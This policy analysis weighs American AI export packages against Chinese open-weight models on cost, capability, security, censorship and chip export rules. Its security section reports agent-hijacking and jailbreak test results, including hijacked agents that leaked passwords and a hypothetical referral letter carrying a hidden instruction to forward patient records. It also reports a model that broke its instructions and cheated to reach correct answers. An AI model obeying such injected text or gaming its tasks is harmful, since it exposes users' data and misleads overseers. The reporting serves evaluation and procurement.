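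That answer is persuasive if the ministry cannot borrow elsewhere and a Chinese state bank is offering to finance a Huawei data centre. It is much weaker if the American seller could afford to lend the ministry the money itself. Microsoft plans to spend about $170 billion on capital projects in 2026. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should risk $40 million on a customer if a company that size will not.

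There are also doubts about how carefully the agencies manage risk. GAO's *Export-Import Bank*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that EXIM could reduce its credit risk by using more data on people and companies behind on debts to the federal government. This is a minor, fixable fault. Bureaucracy Times points out that a standing appropriation covers the DFC's losses on loans, so Congress does not vote on individual deals.

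AI equipment adds another risk because it loses value quickly. If an airline stops paying for an aircraft, the lender can usually take it back and sell it, but the ministry's chips might be worth very little after five years, with two years left on the loan. The ministry would then be paying for an outdated system just when it needed money for a new one. EXIM could protect itself by lending for four years instead of seven, but at 6% interest the ministry's annual payments would rise from about $7.2 million to $11.5 million, and the local firm's offer would look better again.

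## How the American packages compare with Chinese open models for a buyer

An American package offers the fictional health ministry all five layers, while a Chinese open-weight model such as Qwen covers only one. The local firm has to assemble the other four layers, and much of what it uses may be American.

A buyer who chooses a Chinese open model will almost certainly still run it on American chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) reports that American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, and that China cannot make enough advanced ones for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. Nvidia publishes material that helps companies run Chinese models on its hardware. At least 16 hosting companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

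Bresnick and co-authors see a contradiction in the US plan, because every data centre that American companies build abroad makes Chinese models easier to use. This is a bigger problem for Washington than for Nvidia, which earns about the same from a server whether it runs GPT or DeepSeek. But if a ministry runs a small Qwen model on its old servers, nobody sells new chips.

### What a billion tokens costs

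Suppose the ministry wants 200,000 summaries a month. Each one takes 4,000 tokens of patient records as input and produces 1,000 tokens of summary as output, which makes 1 billion tokens a month, four-fifths of them input. The ministry could buy them in four ways:

- **A leading American closed model.** Assume a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro from DeepSeek's own service**, at $1.74 and $3.48.
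- **GPT-5.4 mini**, a small closed model from OpenAI, at $0.75 and $4.50.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented machines that the ministry runs itself.** Assume 16 GPUs in two servers, so that one can fail, at $3 per GPU per hour. That comes to about $35,000 a month. Two engineers at $10,000 a month each bring the total to $55,000.

The DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini prices come from a spring 2026 comparison of the two models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the testing centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other figures are assumptions, and a real buyer should replace them with price quotes, since AI prices change within months.

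| Tokens a month | Leading US closed model | Hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Self-hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $9,000 | $2,100 | $1,500 | $55,000 |
| 10 billion | $90,000 | $20,900 | $15,000 | $55,000 |
| 30 billion | $270,000 | $62,600 | $45,000 | $55,000 |

At its current volume, the ministry would pay by far the most if it ran a large model itself. Self-hosting becomes cheaper than the leading closed model at about 6 billion tokens a month, and cheaper than DeepSeek's own service at about 26 billion, or more than 5 million summaries a month.

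Even that threshold is probably too low. To process 26 billion tokens a month, the machines would have to handle about 10,000 a second, day and night. If doctors wanted their summaries during an eight-hour working day, the machines would have to be about four times as fast, and 16 GPUs might well be too few. A hosting company has less of this problem because it can use idle machines to serve customers in other time zones.

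The choice of model also changes the hardware bill. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (DeepLearning.AI, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). At one byte per parameter it takes up 320 gigabytes, which fits easily on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*), so at the same precision the ministry would need three such servers just to hold one copy.

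The local firm proposed to use servers the ministry already owns, so there would be no rent. These servers could probably run only a much smaller model, but that may be good enough for summaries. Whether the firm is cheaper then depends on the engineers' pay. Two full-time engineers would still cost more than the $9,000 for the leading closed model, but a firm that used the same two engineers to serve ten such customers could charge each of them far less.

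### The cheap American model

On these assumptions, GPT-5.4 mini, an American closed model, is the cheapest way to buy a billion tokens. It is much weaker than OpenAI's best model, but CAISI rated its overall ability close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A buyer who compares DeepSeek only with the most expensive American model will therefore overestimate how much DeepSeek saves.

But the cost of a finished job depends on more than the price per token. On tasks that both models solved, CAISI found DeepSeek cheaper in five of seven sets, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is partly because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, and partly because providers charge less for cached input, which they have recently processed. DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million cached tokens and OpenAI 7.5 cents.

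With the ministry's mix of input and output, DeepSeek becomes cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini once about 70% of the input comes from the cache. The ministry is unlikely to reach that share because patient records differ from one another, but a programming agent that rereads the same files all day could easily reach it. This may partly explain why Chinese models are so popular with developers.

Prices have also moved in DeepSeek's favour since September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

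The leading closed model could still be worth its price. It costs about 3.5 cents more per summary than DeepSeek's hosted model. If a doctor earns $20 an hour, the closed model pays for itself when it saves the doctor more than about six seconds of corrections per summary.

By the same arithmetic, a package with a data centre makes sense only if many ministries, hospitals and companies will share it. The loan in the previous section's example cost the ministry about $7.2 million a year, or $600,000 a month, even at the guaranteed rate. For $600,000, the ministry could buy about 67 billion tokens from the leading closed model, 67 times what it needs each month.

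### Capability and languages

For its spring evaluation, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the results with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and much larger GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method borrowed from school testing. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the probability that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

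The gap between the two models varies widely across the tests in the average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Neither test resembles summarising a medical record, so the ministry would learn more from trying both models on a few hundred of its own records.

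By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI judged it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tasks. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and it included some tasks it had never published, so DeepSeek could not have trained on the answers.

Newer Chinese models have done a little better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Raschka's index, which uses different tests and includes still newer models, puts the current gap at about three months.

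Many foreign buyers care more about how well a model handles their languages than about another month's progress in programming. CAISI's November 2025 tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking included MMMLU, a general-knowledge test translated into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. GPT-5 scored 87.7%, Opus 4 83.8%, Kimi 83.2% and DeepSeek V3.1 82.2%. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored lowest, at 77.7%.

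The closed American models had no great advantage over the Chinese ones, and the American model that a government could download and retrain was the weakest. But these scores are averages across languages, so a model with good French and poor Yoruba could still do well. MMMLU also uses multiple-choice questions, which do not test whether a model can write a letter that a patient would understand.

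### Risks in the model and risks in the service

To get the DeepSeek price in the table, a health ministry would have to send patient records to DeepSeek's servers in China, which many ministries could not accept. The company would hold the records and be subject to Chinese law. It could also change the model, raise the price or end the service.

None of this applies if the ministry downloads the weights and runs them itself, and an American or local host would also keep the records away from DeepSeek. *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) makes the same distinction for Zhipu. Companies that use Zhipu's hosted service may have to consider that it is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names.

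Other risks are in the model's weights, so they remain wherever the buyer runs it. A model may repeat Beijing's account of political events, follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, or behave in ways nobody has yet discovered. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that companies can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin. A buyer may therefore take on these risks unknowingly.

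CAISI mainly tests the models' weights. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the model from Hugging Face, ran it on its own cloud servers, and warned that Z.ai's service might give different results. The findings are therefore useful to buyers who want to run the model themselves, but they don't cover what a Chinese company does with customers' records.

A closed American model has its own risks, because the buyer's records go to the developer or a cloud company and the US government can interfere with supply. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a US export restriction in mid-2026 delayed Anthropic for two weeks before it could give a limited group access to its Mythos 5 model.

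### What the security tests found

Chinese models did badly in early tests. In September 2025 NIST published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

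Another test used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

By July 2026 a different Chinese developer had done much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on its model, GLM-5.2, and none worked. When an automated system designed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Security therefore varies too much among Chinese models for a buyer to judge them as a group.

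The harm from hijacking also depends on what the model is used for. If the ministry's agent can read incoming email and send messages, someone could send it a referral letter containing a hidden instruction to forward patient records. A hijacked model can do far less damage if it only drafts summaries for a doctor to check.

Most official tests since July have measured hacking ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

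GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is stronger. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The research group Epoch AI places it six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

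*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and that these techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper also acknowledges that defenders can benefit from advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic sells a rival product, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

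These findings raise serious public safety concerns, but they give the ministry little reason to reject GLM-5.3, because criminals can download the model whether or not the ministry uses it. The ministry needs better protection for its hospitals either way, and an American package with good security software would help.

In a test by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 sometimes broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A ministry would want to know this before giving the model access to its records. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed such behaviour in their own models in 2026.

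### Censorship depends on the language

A user who asks a Chinese model about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests may get the Chinese government's account. In the September 2025 evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Its answers in Spanish and Arabic showed very little censorship.

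Censorship hardly matters for summarizing medical records in Spanish. It matters much more to an education ministry that wants a history tutor, especially in a country with many Chinese speakers. Developers can reduce it by retraining the model, but they would have to test the result in every language they plan to use. CAISI did not test for censorship in its evaluations of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so its published censorship figures may not apply to the models that buyers are choosing now.

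### How far to trust CAISI

CAISI has an obvious conflict of interest. The Commerce Department, which runs it, is also selling the American packages. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used it to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". (NIST now calls the centre CAISSI, apparently to match the administration's change from "AI" to "SI".)

CAISI's published results are more balanced than Lutnick's statement. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro usually cost less than its nearest American equivalent and that public hijacking attacks failed against GLM-5.2. Neither finding helps sell American models, which is some evidence that the testers report what they measure.

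In its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left on the extra filters that OpenAI and Anthropic place around their models, but added none to the Chinese ones. This is a fair comparison for a buyer who would install the Chinese model without filters. A careful local firm would add its own, which might make the difference smaller.

For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American companies' extra filters to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers may get less capability, particularly in hacking and other sensitive fields.

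The cost comparison used only one American model and counted only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failures. Outsiders cannot repeat the unpublished tests. CAISI also measured how closely models follow the Chinese government's views but ran no matching test for American views, which a minister in Indonesia or Brazil might also want to see.

### Who fixes it afterwards

A downloaded model comes without support from a supplier. The organisation that runs it has to control who can use it, keep logs, watch for misuse and test it for weaknesses, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The supplier of a managed American service does most of this and also replaces the model when a better one comes out.

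The American packages have an advantage here because they include a service, not because the model is American. The ministry can pay the local firm to do the same jobs. Its staff speak the language and may be a short drive from the hospital, but the firm probably has fewer specialists than Microsoft and might go out of business.

Changing models takes work with either option. If the ministry has its own copy of an open model, it can keep using a version that works for as long as it likes, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw an old version and force customers to test a new one. The ministry also has a wide choice if it wants to switch. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems.

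The terms may get worse, however. The House Homeland Security Committee expects Chinese developers to charge more as customers come to depend on them, and cites newer licences that require some large users to negotiate. It compares the models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove. That comparison applies better to a ministry that sends everything to DeepSeek's service than to one that holds its own MIT-licensed copy.

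### American open-weight models

The ministry could also have much of this control with an American model, if the model were good enough. One option is gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025. CAISI compared it with Kimi K2 Thinking and found that gpt-oss did better on one set of hacking challenges but worse on most other tests. On a well-known software engineering test, gpt-oss solved 43% of the problems and Kimi solved 56%.

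Yet gpt-oss was far more popular. A month after its release, Kimi had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same point. Size probably explains much of the gap, since gpt-oss can run on a single powerful GPU and Kimi needs a whole server. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. Developers evidently had no objection to an American open-weight model when it suited their hardware.

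Other American organisations have different reasons to publish. Nvidia can afford to give away its Nemotron models because they create demand for its chips. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights, so a government that worries about what is hidden in a model can examine much more of OLMo than of Qwen. The start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models that could compete with the best.

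These efforts have not closed the gap with Chinese open models. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model is almost three months further behind the leading closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands", and its first recommendation was to build one.

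In July, twenty-five American technology companies made a similar case in an open letter that tied American leadership in AI to a strong supply of open models (Prior, 2026, *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*). They also warned that early restrictions on open-weight models could drive more users to Chinese ones (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Nvidia's support is unsurprising, since it would profit from open models from any country, but the point about users is sound.

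A good American open-weight model would reach people whom the export programme cannot. A developer in Nairobi who wants to retrain a model on Swahili medical notes will download whatever works best. Designating packages for export does not affect that choice, but a better American open-weight model would.

By Raschka's measure, an American developer could match the best Chinese open-weight model by releasing the weights of a closed model that was about three months old, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The United States would therefore not have to give away its most advanced AI.

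### The case for selling closed models

Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the weights of Fable 5.1. Customers still pay for models that are a few months old, and that money helps fund the next ones. If the weights were public, other hosts could take those customers. Alibaba probably had the same problem in mind when it kept Qwen4-Max closed. Someone else, whether Nvidia, a charity or the government, would have to pay for a free American model.

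A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, and can cut off customers who misuse them. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with selected security partners for two weeks and then released the weights to everyone, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open-weight models with such hacking abilities.

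Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that safeguards offer limited protection once a model is public because users can remove them. An open American model would have the same weakness, and Chinese developers could build on it too. These objections to an American release are strongest if the model is better at hacking than anything already available, and much weaker if it writes good Swahili and is no more dangerous than GLM-5.3.

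Many buyers would prefer the closed model anyway. A ministry without engineers may be glad to pay $9,000 a month for an excellent service that someone else maintains, especially if the alternative is hiring two engineers who are hard to recruit and even harder to retain. The case for closed models is weakest when a government wants to retrain the model, keep its records on its own machines, or be sure the system will still work after a dispute with Washington. To compete for those buyers, the American side needs an open-weight model as good as Kimi, which it does not yet have.

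## The chip licensing rules that designated firms must still pass

American companies face little Chinese competition abroad in advanced chips, but they often need US government permission to sell them there. On 16 November 2026, the day it designated the 33 packages, the Commerce Department released a 132-page rule that makes some of those sales harder. As an "interim final" rule, it took effect on 19 November, but Commerce is collecting public comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change some details.

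The rule limits how much computing power data centres can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. It also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers.

The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, and with it the export classification for AI model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's commentary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This removes one obstacle for the packages, because an American developer no longer faces that control when it installs a closed model in a foreign data centre.

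### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them. It could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without any chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

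A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same control covers Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes.

"Significant" means a total processing performance, or TPP, of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 chips of about the same speed. A project of that size would need a licence, but a Chinese retailer's customer-service system probably would not.

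Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites, because linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster. If a data centre takes on large Chinese customers after the chips are sold, even a year later, its operator needs a licence then. Operators whose data centres already had such customers must get one by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or risk losing access to future American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because it considers them less of a security threat.

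A package that serves a foreign health ministry from dedicated servers will rarely trigger this control. But a cloud company that serves the ministry from a large shared data centre must know who its other customers are and who owns them. This applies to American companies too.

### Two sales of the same chips in Indonesia

Suppose a designated consortium finds two customers in Jakarta that each want 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips. One is an Indonesian company that plans to rent out computing power from its own data centre to local hospitals. The other is the Indonesian subsidiary of an American cloud company, and it plans to serve the same hospitals from a building across the road.

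The consortium needs a licence to sell to the Indonesian company. It has to tell the bureau who owns the company and who will use the chips, and then wait for a case-by-case decision. American export regulations set a general limit of 90 days, but time spent on officials' questions may not count towards it. Meanwhile the consortium cannot promise a delivery date, and a bank may hesitate to lend for a data centre that might never get its chips. The company will need another licence when it replaces the chips in a few years.

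The subsidiary's order needs no licence because its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The consortium files the required reports and ships the chips.

This exemption depends on who owns the buyer, whatever the buyer does with the chips. The Indonesian company needs a licence even if all its customers are hospitals. Under the new controls, the American subsidiary could rent about 760 of its 1,000 chips to Alibaba without one, as long as no linked data centre was also serving Chinese companies. (An H200 has the same TPP as an H100.)

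There is a reasonable case for treating the two buyers differently. American courts can punish an American parent company far more easily than an Indonesian one, and a large cloud company would risk its whole business by letting chips disappear. But the rule gives Indonesian companies a good reason to own the building and lease it to an American company that owns the chips.

The rule also complicates Kratsios's offer in New Delhi that American companies would build data centres for other countries to own. In these five countries, such a deal now needs a licence unless an American company keeps the chips. An American company could not avoid this by running the data centre for three years and then handing it to the ministry, because the rule covers transfers within each country as well as shipments to it.

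### What priority review could change

Priority review could move the Indonesian company's application up the queue. If it cut a three-month wait to one month, the hospitals would get their system two months earlier. Priority review would not help the American subsidiary, which has no application to speed up, so it is most useful to consortia that sell hardware to local owners.

Licence applications that get priority must still meet the same criteria. The bureau mainly needs to know who owns the Indonesian data centre and who will use it, and Commerce will usually not have checked either when it designated the package.

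The officials who promote the packages also have little say over these decisions. Other departments, including State, Defense and Energy, normally take part in licensing. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The evidence of diversion

The government imposed the five-country requirement because it considers chips sent to those countries more likely than usual to end up in China. It controls rented computing because Chinese developers could use rented chips in any country to train models that help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks.

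The best-known evidence concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Earlier in 2026, after the FBI asked for help tracing the chips, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there and found server racks without GPUs. The empty racks suggest that the chips never reached their intended destination, but they don't show where the chips went.

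Malaysia's trade ministry is also checking whether chips that the company Speedmatrix imported have since left the country lawfully, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia has required permits for exporting such chips since July 2025, so its government, like Washington, sees a risk.

The case for Brazil is much weaker. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the bureau published no country-by-country evidence. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely explanation is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company is China's ByteDance, plans to use a large data centre. TikTok's video recommendations might well be exempt from the control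 on rented computing. If so, the country requirement would let Washington review chips that a Brazilian company bought for TikTok's use. That would be a coherent reason to list Brazil, but it has little to do with smuggling. The requirement also means that a Brazilian hospital that wants the same chips now has to apply for a licence.

### The scandal at Nvidia

Megaspeed is also central to the scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites a report in The Hill that he had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed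 Nvidia to find out whether its advanced chips reached China and whether it misled investors. Nvidia still leads one of the 33 packages.

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), described the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after news reports that it had ignored smuggling. The rule came out on the day Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and Reuters noted that Trump often takes action against Beijing before such meetings.

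The scandal probably influenced the rule's timing more than its contents. Officials could hardly have written all 132 pages in the four days after Huang resigned, and Wiley's lawyers call the rule "long-awaited".

### Approvals for China itself

On the day the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the same bureau's licences for chip sales to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the bureau approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each have received 75,000 from Nvidia. The records mark these sales "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has said it stopped sending H200s to China despite holding some licences.

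The approvals came after the bureau began in January to review exports of chips like the H200 to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limited total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

The Indonesian company and Alibaba could therefore both apply for H200s, and the bureau would consider each application on its merits. Alibaba would face stricter conditions and could not expect newer chips. Even so, its 75,000 chips would have had about 100 times the computing power that triggers the new rule's licence requirement for a data centre serving Chinese companies. It is hard to see why US officials should worry more about 1,000 H200s in a Jakarta hospital network than about 75,000 at the company that develops Qwen.

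One defence of licensing is that with a licence, American officials at least know where the chips are supposed to be, which they did not know about Megaspeed's chips. This is a decent argument for licensing, but a weaker one for exempting every American-owned buyer and then approving large sales to China.

### Licences for chips, free downloads for models

A developer in Jakarta can download Qwen in an afternoon without any government's permission, while a licence for a new American data centre may take months. On this view, the rule slows the sales that the export programme is supposed to speed up, in some of Southeast Asia's most important markets.

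The delay favours Chinese models less directly than this comparison implies, because the licence requirement applies to chips, whichever model runs on them. An Indonesian company that wanted 1,000 new H200s to run Qwen would also have to apply. American closed models that already run in American-owned data centres need no new licence for each customer. The delay mainly disadvantages packages that include new, locally owned hardware. If buyers of those packages tire of waiting, many will use the servers they already have, which are often better suited to a small Qwen model than to anything in an American package.

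The control on rented computing could also reduce Nvidia's sales. Some data centres in Singapore and Malaysia buy American chips largely to serve Chinese customers. If they can't get licences, they may have to give up either the chips or the customers, and those that keep their Chinese customers will buy fewer chips from Nvidia. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said companies there would find it "progressively harder" to avoid choosing between the United States and China, EconoTimes reported.

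Supporters of the rule think this is worth it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. The argument is also commercial. Chinese developers have trained models on rented American chips in Southeast Asia, and those models compete with American ones. Without those chips, their next models may be worse or arrive later, which would give foreign buyers more reason to pay for an American one.

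That could help American exporters more than a few months' delay hurts them, but the benefit would come slowly. The rule does not affect models already downloaded, and Chinese developers can still use domestic chips, small amounts of rented computing and any American chips that Washington approves. The harm to a consortium with an Indonesian buyer, however, began on 19 November.

### Qatar's agreement

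Four days after the rule took effect, Commerce announced its agreement with Qatar for up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. A third of them would go to QAI and the rest to American-run data centres.

Qatar still needs licences, because it belongs to one of the groups of countries for which the rule restored older licence requirements. But its government now has a promise from Washington that covers just over two years of chip purchases, so QAI can plan buildings and power supplies for 100,000 chips. The Indonesian company has to apply for each order without knowing whether it will be approved, and cannot be sure of getting even 1,000 chips.

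The U.S. Department of Commerce says that the agreement has rigorous requirements for physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance throughout. Like the November rule, these requirements address the risks that chips will disappear and that Chinese companies will use them remotely. The agreement also favours American operators but guarantees Qatar's own company a share.

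Qatar had a lot to offer in return. Commerce presents the agreement as a successor to the economic partnership Trump announced with Qatar in May 2025, worth "at least $1.2 trillion", including direct investment in the United States. That is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, so the figure is better read as a sign of political commitment than as a budget. Indonesia has far more potential users of American AI but much less money to invest abroad.

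Singapore may be seeking something similar. Its ministries are talking to American officials about the scope of the rule and exploring ways to give local companies trusted access to advanced chips. If they reach an agreement on access, a consortium selling to a Singaporean data centre will probably gain much more from that agreement than from its own priority in the licensing queue.

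## Why foreign governments hesitate to depend on American AI

If Washington refuses a licence for new chips, a country can keep using the ones it has, but a closed model can stop working the same evening. Every customer of Anthropic's two most advanced models lost access on 12 June 2026, while American companies were still applying to the Commerce Department for the export programme.

Foreign officials usually discuss the risk of depending on American AI as a matter of sovereignty. If a ministry rents an American model, the developer or the US government could cut off access, raise the price or add restrictions. A model the ministry has downloaded keeps working, though the ministry still needs chips, new versions and people who can run the system.

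### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June and was offering Mythos 5, a more powerful version, to a small group of organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on a Friday afternoon to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, but its other models kept working.

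Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter, which 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026) summarises from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic would need a case-by-case licence before it supplied either model to a foreigner anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. He cited a law on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

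The trouble had started when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to provide information about how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic answered that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official said the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust.

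Foreign customers could hardly have expected this. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary security reviews of advanced models before their release, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with new safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Foreign customers, who had no part in the negotiations, had gone 19 days without Fable 5 and got back a more limited version.

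The order probably did little practical harm. A week after it was issued, Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, pointed out in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and that most European work did not need the very best model. Shamir also noted that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure, but the export programme is meant to change that. If a health ministry's referral system had run on Fable 5, the ministry would have had to switch to another model on a Friday night.

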